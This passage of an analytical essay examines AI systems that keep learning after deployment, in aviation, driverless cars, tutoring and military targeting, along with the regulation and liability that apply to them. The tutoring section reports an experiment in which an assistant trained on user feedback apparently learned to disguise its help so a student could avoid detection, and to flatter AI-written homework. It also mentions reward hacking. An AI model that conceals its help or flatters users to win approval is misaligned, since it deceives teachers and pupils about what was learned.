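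The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards formal rules. Its first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, covered only models frozen at the time of approval. A second edition followed in March 2024, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a third among work planned up to 2027. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the rules cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

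The proposal includes both supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in data without such answers. Neither term specifies whether a model may keep training in flight. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) mentions room for "controlled experimentation with AI", which could eventually include adaptive systems. Neither regulator appears to have published a way to approve a system that keeps learning in flight. Airlines could still supply data from their flights for a new version, which would need approval before use.

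### Updates to a whole fleet of cars

A driverless car company also uses its cars' experience to improve each new version of their software. The cars record what happens on the road, and the company picks out situations they handled badly. Engineers use these to retrain parts of the software or rewrite its rules, then test the result and send it to the fleet. An update can spread a lesson from one car to thousands of others within days, but it can spread a mistake just as quickly.

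Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault introduced by a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing and children may have been crossing the road.

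Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring recorded the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there were no collisions.

A staged release might not have caught the fault. If Waymo had first run the new software on 1 per cent of its cars for the seven weeks in which the citations occurred, the expected number of citations would have been 0.12, with about an 11 per cent chance of at least one. Waymo's own monitoring could find cases that police missed, but the cars in a small trial would still have encountered few school buses.

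The correction may not have been enough either. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into the recall. The agency said most of the incidents it was examining had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

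Learning may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did. Driverless cars commonly use trained models to predict what other road users will do, and Waymo could have retrained one on data from its fleet. The recall report mentions only changes to the prediction method. If learning was involved, it happened before the release, since the unsafe behaviour appeared with a particular version and did not develop gradually in individual cars. The case is better evidence that changing one component can make an older feature dangerous, a risk the FDA's impact assessment is meant to catch.

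Fleet updates can also make cars safer. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), a release from November 2024 made collisions with gates and chains much less likely, and the whole fleet had it within seven weeks.

### Comparing the fields

| | Medical image reader | Adaptive flight controller | Driverless taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Hours to years | Seconds | Seconds |
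| Quality of feedback | Good if a specialist reads every image | Immediate, but depends on working sensors and wiring | Plentiful for ordinary driving, sparse for rare situations |
| Ease of rollback | Easy for the software, but missed diagnoses remain | Little or no time in flight | Days for the whole fleet |
| Exposed to one update | Patients at every hospital that installs it | Those aboard one aircraft, if each adapts separately | Passengers and other road users around about 3,000 cars |

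A system that learns in use needs more than fast feedback to be safe when it can cause harm just as fast. The X-15's controller received new measurements continuously, but it could respond wrongly to them many times before a person could understand what was happening. A car that learned while driving would have a similar problem. It would also encounter some of the most dangerous situations too rarely to learn from them. If it passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, that could look like a success unless someone counted it as an error.

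Waymo can update its cars quickly because it owns them all, and it can limit what they do while engineers work on a correction. After some cars entered motorway construction zones at speed, the company restricted motorway driving until it had an update (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). An aircraft in the air has fewer options, although a simpler backup controller may help if it can take over in time.

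If each car learned separately, a mistake would affect fewer people, but Waymo would have 3,067 versions of the software to test. Shared updates are therefore attractive in transport, provided the company can detect and correct faults quickly.

Image-reading software of the kind the FDA describes is probably the best place to try automatic updates. It only changes the order in which a radiologist reads the images, and the radiologist's findings provide a regular check on its errors. A manufacturer could let the software adjust itself within narrow limits at one hospital, and restore the previous version if it began to miss more misplaced tubes. A badly ordered queue could still delay urgent treatment, so the limits would have to cover how long the most urgent images wait as well as how many tubes the software flags.

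## Learning systems in education

A radiologist will normally find a misplaced feeding tube that image-reading software has missed. If a tutoring program moves a pupil on from fractions too early, however, the mistake may not show until the pupil struggles with algebra a year later. By then, a change of teacher or a long illness could just as easily explain the difficulty.

### How a tutoring system adapts

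An adaptive tutoring system estimates what a pupil knows, chooses the next task and updates the estimate from the result. One long-established method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either learned or not. After a correct answer, it updates the odds that the pupil has learned the skill:

new odds = old odds × P(correct if learned) / P(correct if not learned)

Suppose pupils who have learned a skill answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the others guess correctly 20 per cent of the time. Each correct answer then makes the odds that the pupil has learned the skill 4.5 times as high. A starting probability of 50 per cent rises to 82 per cent after one correct answer and 95 per cent after two. The program then moves on, even if the pupil copied both answers from a chatbot.

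*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system for teaching Python programming. Beginners rarely get code right first time, so a record of right and wrong answers would suggest that they never learn. Instead, the system uses a language model to judge how many serious attempts a pupil made and how productive the pupil's conversation with the tutor chatbot was. It uses these judgements to estimate the pupil's starting level, ceiling and speed of learning. It then simulates many sequences of tasks, sets the first task from the most promising one, and repeats the process after each result.

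This is memory-based learning, because the system updates a record of each pupil while its general method stays fixed. A wrong estimate affects one pupil, but if a vendor also adjusts the method using everyone's results, a bad adjustment could affect all of them and go unnoticed for a long time. A researcher needs roughly 16/d² pupils in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) between them. For d = 0.1, that means 1,600 pupils per group, more than most schools have. Yet a loss of that size equals four to six months of schooling by the conversion Chung and colleagues use.

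Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that developers mostly test chatbots for harm that is visible at one moment, and so miss changes in users that build up over months, such as the loss of a skill they have stopped practising.

### Liking, scoring and remembering

A tutoring system can collect a pupil's rating immediately and the next answer within minutes. What the pupil remembers months later is much better evidence of learning, but the system will have updated many times by then. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) lists such delayed and noisy measurements among the main problems of using reinforcement learning in education.

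Quick signals can be misleading: ratings can reward flattery, as they did with chatbots, and scores can rise while pupils learn less. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school pupils practised maths with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those with access did 48 per cent better in practice than those without, but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without it. A system that trained itself on the practice scores would have reinforced the behaviour that raised them, despite the worse exam results.

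Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the same pattern in ALEKS, an adaptive maths platform with over four million students a year. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving objects on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. In supervised college placement tests, the odds of answering word problems correctly also fell relative to graph problems, by 25 per cent. If students had previously got 60 per cent right, that would mean about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent.

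Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used a chatbot, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. But it is hard to think of an explanation other than chatbot use for scores that fall under supervision and rise without it. On an adaptive platform, copying also harms the teaching that follows, because the system treats the copied answers as evidence that the student is ready for harder work.

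Developers can choose a reward that is closer to learning than either ratings or scores. In *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data*, a 2026 paper on choosing exercises from past records, a correct answer earns more the harder the exercise is, and a wrong answer earns nothing. For a pupil of ability x and an exercise of difficulty a, measured from the easiest, the average reward is

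a × P(correct), where P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − x))

For a pupil with an ability of 2, the average reward would be 0.73 for exercises of difficulty 1, 1.00 for difficulty 2 and 0.81 for difficulty 3. The system would choose difficulty 2, where this pupil succeeds half the time. That is sensible teaching, but the paper acknowledges that the reward does not directly measure learning. A pupil who copies answers would also produce a very high reward.

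### A student who wants the homework done

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, went further and trained an assistant on whatever its users wrote next. After each answer, a second model reads the user's reply and votes +1 if the work moved forward, −1 if the user complained or asked for a change, and 0 if the reply is unclear. If the reply explains what was wrong, this model also writes a corrective hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely each word of the old answer would have been if the assistant had known it. In simplified form, each word gets the score

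vote + ln(probability with hint / probability without hint)

If the vote is −1 and the hint lowers a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is −1 − 0.69 = −1.69, and training makes the word less likely. The system updates the weights after every 16 training samples while the user keeps working, so nobody checks a new version before it goes into use.

To test this, the researchers had a language model play a student solving school maths problems. The main text describes a student who wants the homework done without being caught using AI. The assistant learned to write one casual paragraph instead of using bold type and numbered steps. In an earlier version of the experiment, learning to do this took 36 problems. The language model playing the student also scored how well the assistant's first answers suited the student, and the average rose from 0.17 to 0.81 after 16 updates. It reached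 only 0.23 when the assistant learned from votes of approval or disapproval alone, and 0.72 when it learned only from hints, which were a few words of correction, so the hints taught it far more than the votes did.

In the current version, the assistant took 19.2 sessions to meet the simulated student's wishes when it learned from the student alone, and 11.6 sessions when it used one model for the student and two other simulated users, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Sharing probably helped because the model had more replies to learn from.

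However, the paper is inconsistent about what this student wanted. The instructions in its appendix describe a confused student who asks for step-by-step explanations, and they forbid the student from asking the assistant to hide its help. An assistant trained on that student would have learned to explain things more simply, which is no cause for concern. The evidence that the assistant learned to hide its help is therefore weaker than the main text suggests.

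The simulated teacher wanted friendly comments on the homework, and the assistant's feedback changed from "Correct. Well done!" to "Your step-by-step approach is fantastic!" In the earlier version, the assistant was praising homework that AI had written. Both users got what they asked for, but neither set of replies showed whether a pupil understood the maths.

A learner's wishes are a good guide to tone but not to how much help to give, because a pupil who sincerely wants to learn may also want to finish quickly. OpenClaw-RL instructs its voting model to treat every request for a change as a failure. In one conversation from Chung and colleagues' trial, a pupil learning Python asked for the answer, and the chatbot asked what the pupil had tried so far. If the pupil had repeated the request, OpenClaw-RL would probably have voted −1 and written a hint to give the answer next time.

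The experiment used a simulated student, not a real pupil. The simulated student could not learn any maths, and it corrected the assistant more patiently than most teenagers would. The experiment shows that a small model can adapt to a user's stated preference within a few dozen tasks, but not whether real pupils would push a tutor towards doing their work, or how much learning they would lose if it did.

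### When adaptive teaching has worked

Researchers have tried to improve teaching with reinforcement learning since the 1960s. In 2019, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed 41 experiments. In 21 of them, a teaching policy learned from data beat every alternative tested, and in ten there was no difference.

The outcome depended heavily on the subject. Learned policies outperformed the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies of vocabulary and similar material, where each item stands alone and psychologists have good models of forgetting. They did not clearly succeed where topics build on one another, as in most school maths. Of 15 classroom studies, three found a clear benefit and four found one only for weaker pupils. Many of the successful policies had also been compared with weak alternatives, such as tasks in random order.

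*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* concludes from the review that theories of how people learn improve the results. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) takes this approach in a system that decides when to let a student use generative AI. The system's reward includes terms based on theories such as productive failure, the idea that people learn from struggling with a problem before they see the solution. But it also includes a large term for finishing the task, which a student can do without learning much.

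Doroudi and colleagues chose a teaching policy because several models of pupils predicted it would outperform the alternatives, but it made no difference in the classroom. The pupils and the order of the problems differed from those in the data used to build the models. This is a reason for a system to learn from its current pupils, but doing so means experimenting on them.

### Moving pupils to the better option early

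An ordinary experiment gives each of two versions of a lesson to half the pupils until the end, even if one version looks worse after a week. A bandit algorithm gives more and more pupils the version that seems to be working better. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019) simulated the effects of this approach in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*. Pupils did better on average than in an ordinary experiment, but researchers needed at least twice as many of them to detect a real difference reliably, because so few saw the less favoured version.

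False discoveries also became more common, especially when weaker pupils started first. An invented example shows why. Two explanations are equally good. The first 100 pupils are weaker, split evenly between the two, and 40 per cent of them answer the next question correctly. By luck one explanation, A, edges ahead, so 90 of the next 100 pupils get it. These pupils are stronger, and 80 per cent answer correctly. The totals are

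A: (20 + 72) / 140 = 66 per cent

B: (20 + 8) / 60 = 47 per cent

An even split throughout would have given 60 per cent for both. A tutoring system that learns this way could stop using a good explanation for all future pupils.

Rafferty and colleagues still see a case for bandit experiments when samples are large and the mix of pupils stays steady. A long bandit experiment gave fewer pupils the worse version than a short ordinary experiment whose winner then went to everyone else. A vendor with a million users could gather the larger sample, but it would still have to decide what counts as success. A bandit rewarded for the next correct answer will favour the explanation that produces it, whether or not pupils remember the material at the end of the school year.

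### Trials that take the tutor away

The best recent evidence on remembering comes from Chung and colleagues' five-month trial in ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All the pupils had the same lessons and the same tutor chatbot, but half got tasks chosen by the adaptive system and half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 pupils analysed, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a written exam taken without devices. The advantage was 0.22 for beginners and almost zero for pupils who already knew some Python. Both groups completed about the same number of tasks, but the adaptive group seems to have worked longer on them.

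Other trials tested over shorter periods or compared different things:

- In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi studied 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Those who had help from Google's LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on the following topics, against 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone.
- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared the Medly platform with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16. Medly users scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but 31 per cent of pupils never took the final test, and more of them dropped out of the comparison group.
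- *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutors on questions from the GRE, an American test for graduate applicants. Students sat the test straight after a one-hour session, so it says little about what they kept.

None of these trials appears to have tested a tutor that retrained itself on pupils' reactions. Chung and colleagues set up their system using an earlier pilot study, and during the course it updated its estimates of individual pupils. StudentBench's tutors were existing models with written instructions. The researchers kept the final test away from the tutors to prevent reward hacking. That would be much harder with a product that learns from the same exam season every year. The good results therefore support well-designed AI tutors, some of which adapt to each pupil, but they do not show that a tutor stays good once its method starts to change.

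### Children's data and consent

The pupils in Taipei gave informed consent, and a university ethics board approved the trial. A company that compares two teaching methods in a product update often does so without informed consent or ethics approval, although the pupils are taking part in much the same experiment.

Under EU data protection law, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 if a member state lowers the limit. Below that age, a parent must consent. Schools often rely on their public duty to teach instead of consent, since a pupil can hardly refuse software that a teacher has assigned. That duty justifies keeping a record of a pupil's work on fractions in order to teach that pupil. It is a much weaker justification for using the pupil's mistakes to improve a product for other customers, and a vendor that does so for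 its own purposes is legally responsible for that use, separately from the school. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission said in 2025 that companies need separate parental consent before passing data on children under 13 to others for training AI.

If parents withdraw consent, the vendor can delete the estimates stored in a pupil's record, but nobody can reliably remove what a shared model's weights have learned from that pupil. The simplest protection is to keep what the system learns about each pupil in a separate record and to exclude children's conversations from shared training unless their parents have agreed.

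### What vendors, schools and teachers owe pupils

The EU AI Act treats four educational uses as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating what people have learned, judging what level of education they should get, and detecting cheating in tests. The second explicitly includes cases where the results steer a pupil's learning, so it should cover most adaptive tutors in schools once the postponed rules apply in December 2027. These rules probably don't cover a general chatbot that a teenager uses at home, even if it does more of the teaching. The Act already bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from their faces or voices in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a vendor can't use boredom detected by a camera as a reward signal.

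Under the Act, the vendor is normally the provider and the school is the deployer. The vendor has to assess the system and monitor it throughout its life. The school has to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. Public schools must also assess the system's effects on pupils' rights before using it.

In practice, what the vendor, the school and the teacher can each see matters more. Only the vendor has enough pupils to detect a loss of a tenth of a standard deviation, so it should test a sample of them months later, without help, and compare the results across versions of the system. A school can check whether the results hold for its own pupils, including those with disabilities or a different first language. A teacher can ask a pupil the program rates at 95 per cent to work through an example on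 paper.

A teacher with six classes of 30 pupils can't recheck every estimate the program makes. If the vendor changed how the program calculates its estimates without telling anyone, the teacher could be unfairly blamed for the errors. The school shares the blame if it ignored teachers' warnings or bought the system without asking how it changes.

A pupil whose only harm is having learned less is unlikely to receive compensation, because the EU's product liability rules cover injuries and damaged property but not lost learning. A school's strongest protection is probably its contract, which can require the supplier to give notice of every change to the teaching method and to let the school keep the old version until the end of the school year.

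## Learning systems in military use

An army at war often can't leave its targeting software unchanged for a week, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage, vehicles and jamming. Software that stays the same will begin to miss its targets or hit the wrong ones. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let their systems learn from use, although people can die if a system learns the wrong thing.

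### What armies are known to do

There appears to be no documented case of a weapon that changes its own weights during an attack. Many reports call weapons autonomous, but this means that the weapon picks its own targets, not that it keeps learning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* lists several examples, including Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, which can reportedly select and attack targets without a radio link. Software that stays fixed after deployment could do both of these tasks.

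In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones in Operation Spiderweb. Operators chose the targets, but each drone could adjust its path after losing its signal and recognise aircraft through its camera. Such a drone reacts to new images, and anything it learns during the flight is lost when it explodes.

The closest known attempt at learning during a mission is a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2012 to help aircraft learn in flight how to jam unfamiliar radars. How far such systems now adapt in service is secret.

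Retraining between missions is better documented. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI had gathered two million hours of footage, which its founder wanted to use to train AI. Kateryna Bondar, who studied Ukraine's drone industry in 2025, found that developers there favour small models that are trained on small datasets, run on cheap chips and are quick to update. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that allies would be able to train their own models on the country's combat data. None of this shows which footage was used to train which drone's software, or whether the retrained software made more mistakes than the version it replaced.

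Armies also use decision-support tools, which suggest targets for people to approve. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. It had learned from the records of known militants, and one source said the training data also included civil defence workers. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, though they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The report does not establish that Lavender learned from the strikes that followed. Retraining such a tool on an army's own strike records would create a feedback loop if those records listed everyone killed as a militant.

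### Training data from a battlefield

Military systems face an enemy that is constantly trying to deceive them, while chatbot developers face only some users who plant false data. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. An army that logged such hits as successes and trained on the footage would teach its software to attack wooden decoys. Russia has covered parked bombers with car tyres, and an American military official said in 2024 that this makes it hard for image-recognition models to identify the object as an aircraft. Retraining on pictures of tyre-covered bombers might fix the problem until Russia tried something else.

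A system can also learn from an enemy's conduct in ways that endanger civilians. If enemy soldiers illegally carry ammunition in ambulances, software trained on footage of this may learn to treat ambulances as targets.

Armies often learn late, or never, who their strikes hit. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on vehicles, and 50 of them hit civilian vehicles. Investigators check a fifth of the wrecks and find ten mistakes. If the army counts every unchecked strike as correct, it records an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent. The other 40 civilian vehicles go into the training data as military ones, and the next version of the system learns to attack vehicles that look like them. A radiologist who reads every image would catch the equivalent mistake, but nobody can safely inspect every wreck behind enemy lines.

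There is also pressure to release new versions before anyone can test them properly. Showing that a version mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 for a target takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error, and an army may not have that many suitable images. In a letter about American policy, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad as a result.

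A faulty version of a military system can kill people before it is rolled back, and secrecy makes faults harder to correct. Waymo had to publish a report on its school-bus fault, but an army may classify the footage, the software and the investigation, leaving allies that use the same model unaware of the fault.

### When retraining calls for a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The United States and Turkey, among others, never joined the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own rules.

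Article 36 was written for weapons that stay the same after the review, and it doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes a new one. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft from a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), proposes that states should review any modification that significantly changes a system's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

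Retraining a target-recognition model can easily meet that test. A commander who sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a valley relies on the model to recognise them. If retraining causes the model to classify lorries with improvised metal plating as armoured vehicles, the same order now covers those lorries too, perhaps including a farmer's. A change that only makes the drone fly better in fog could also matter, if it allows attacks in conditions where the camera can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

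Because of the word "significantly", an army could change a system gradually through many small updates, none of which alone requires a review. Reviewers should compare each update with the version that passed the review, as with an update gate. Reviewers could also approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.

It may also be unclear which components belong to the weapon. In September 2026 the expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together", and dropped an earlier requirement that they be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari, in *EJIL: Talk!*'s "Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2026), points out that in a network of sensors, analysis software and weapons, the combination that carries out an attack can change from one moment to the next. Components that are not weapons might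 then need an Article 36 review because they could contribute to an attack. On that reading, retraining an image-analysis program at headquarters could modify every weapon that uses its results. Sari doubts whether the group intended the description to reach that far.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It has three layers of requirements for a changed system.

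Any change after the first operational tests must undergo appropriate further testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states (conditions in which the system might behave differently). The Pentagon's operational test office directs this work. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46, so it may struggle to keep up with frequent updates.

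The military services must also conduct a legal review when they modify a weapon. For some autonomous weapons, three senior officials have to approve the system before development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval from them if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved, so that the original approval no longer covers it. Retraining a system because the enemy has changed tactics could therefore require new approval even if the algorithm stays much the same.

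In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules, so these seem to apply even then. Before a weapon goes into use, the directive also requires evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. Retesting slows these corrections, and the directive sets no minimum time or number of trials for either.

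These rules mostly don't apply to decision-support tools, because the directive covers only weapon systems. A program that recommends targets could retrain every night without being subject to them, even though its mistakes might kill as many people as a drone's. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software and decisions that leads to a strike as a weapon system.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023. It is not yet clear whether a new version will keep the retesting rules.

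### The Red Cross position and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and to restrict the targets, duration, area and scale of use for all others. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an ICRC statement issued during the Geneva conference that November, repeated that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

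A weapon that learned new target criteria during an attack would probably fall under the proposed ban, because nobody could test the new criteria before the weapon fired. Retraining between missions is compatible with the ICRC's position if the army can show how the new version behaves. Preventing a weapon from learning after deployment doesn't guarantee that it is predictable.

The expert group's December 2025 draft takes a similar approach. It prohibits using an autonomous weapon whose effects can't be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. The clause that deals most directly with continual learning says that states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

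The draft doesn't define mission parameters. If they include only the permitted target type, area and duration, a drone could change what it classifies as an armoured vehicle during a flight and still comply with all of them. The clause would then allow the most dangerous kind of learning. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) records concerns from a January 2026 consultation about the word "significantly" and about AI systems that receive continuous updates.

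The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report seems to retain some version of the clause. In a transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey said that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. But the text changed substantially in the final days. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

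On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but that the conference did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. No international rule yet deals specifically with weapons that learn, so the general laws of war have to cover them.

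### A retrained drone and an ambulance

In a hypothetical case, an army reviews and approves a drone that finds and attacks military vehicles. Three months later it retrains the drone's recognition model on combat footage, much of which shows the enemy moving ammunition in white vans. The new version finds more supply vehicles. Nobody repeats the legal review or tests the model on ambulances. A commander sends the drone to patrol a road near a hospital, and it destroys a clearly marked ambulance, killing the driver and two patients.

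Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by their subordinates. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires that the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit such crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate did. For example, it could apply if a drone crew watched the new version attack ambulances and kept launching it, and the commander should have known and did nothing.

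The prosecution would then have to rely on the commander's own decision to launch the drone, and the result would depend on what the commander knew about the update:

- The commander received only a note saying that the update improved the recognition of supply vehicles. This is probably not a war crime, because the commander neither intended to hit an ambulance nor knew that it would happen.
- Two days earlier, a neighbouring unit had reported that the new version locked on to an ambulance. The commander read the report and launched anyway. This looks reckless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.
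- The commander saw the ambulance on the screen, had time to call off the attack and let it continue. This could be an intentional attack on a protected vehicle.

Even in the mildest case, the commander had a duty to take all feasible precautions, which includes checking that a target is military. The American directive also requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and certification. An American commander who knew that nobody had tested the new version could face discipline without being guilty of a war crime. But holding commanders responsible works only if somebody tells them which version they have and what has changed. Otherwise the commander could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision made by whoever released the update.

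Sparrow argued that blaming officers becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. In this case the update matters more than the drone's autonomy, because a commander who knew of the fault could have kept the drone away from the hospital. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks and attack unlawfully, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

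A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is found guilty, and must make reparation if they break the laws of war. If the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, skipping a required review of the retrained model would itself be a breach, as would launching the drone without taking feasible precautions. The expert group's draft adds that states must have effective ways to investigate possible violations, and that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". An army could hardly carry out a serious investigation of the ambulance strike if it had deleted the version of the model involved.

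State responsibility also has a gap, because an attack based on an honest and reasonable mistake may not break the law. If the army had repeated the review, tested the model thoroughly and still missed the fault, the victims' families might have no legal right to compensation. Some armies make voluntary payments in such cases. There is a good argument for making these payments automatic when the mistake came from software the army chose to retrain, since the army gained the military advantage of the update.

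### Where developers stand

Developers of military systems face less legal pressure than the maker of the household assistant. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims against the makers of the Aegis air defence system, brought after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

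The *Boyle* defence suits a fixed product better than one that changes. A company that retrains a model every week under contract might struggle to show that the government had approved precise specifications for the version that struck the ambulance. It would also have to tell the government about any new faults it had found. If the army retrains the model itself, the company may not know about a fault. No court appears to have ruled on either situation.

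Developers can also refuse certain uses. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. A developer can enforce such a refusal more easily while it hosts the model. Once an army has its own copy of the weights, it can retrain the model to ignore the developer's limits.

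### Whether adaptation can spare civilians

Russia told the September 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument for adaptation deserves an answer, because refusing all updates would also lead to deaths. A model trained before a war won't recognise local ambulances, or families fleeing in old army lorries. Soldiers learn to recognise them within days. A drone that can't learn will keep making the same mistake, whereas a corrected model could be installed on every drone overnight.

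The argument depends on the army finding its mistakes and wanting to correct them. In the example of the 1,000 strikes, training on the army's own records would make the drone more dangerous to civilians, because 40 of the 50 mistakes looked like successes. Hits on military targets are also easier to count than civilians spared, so an update is more likely to improve the drone's targeting than its protection of civilians.

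A more accurate weapon can also lead to more strikes. If an update reduces the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles from 5 to 4 per cent, and the army responds by increasing its strikes from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of civilian vehicles hit rises from 50 to 80.

An army can get almost all of the benefit of learning without letting a weapon learn during an attack. It can collect reports of mistakes, including those from hospitals and aid agencies, add verified examples to the training data and test the new version on protected vehicles and buildings before sending it out. That might take several days, during which the old version would keep making its known mistakes. Commanders could reduce the harm by keeping the drones away from the places where those mistakes happen.
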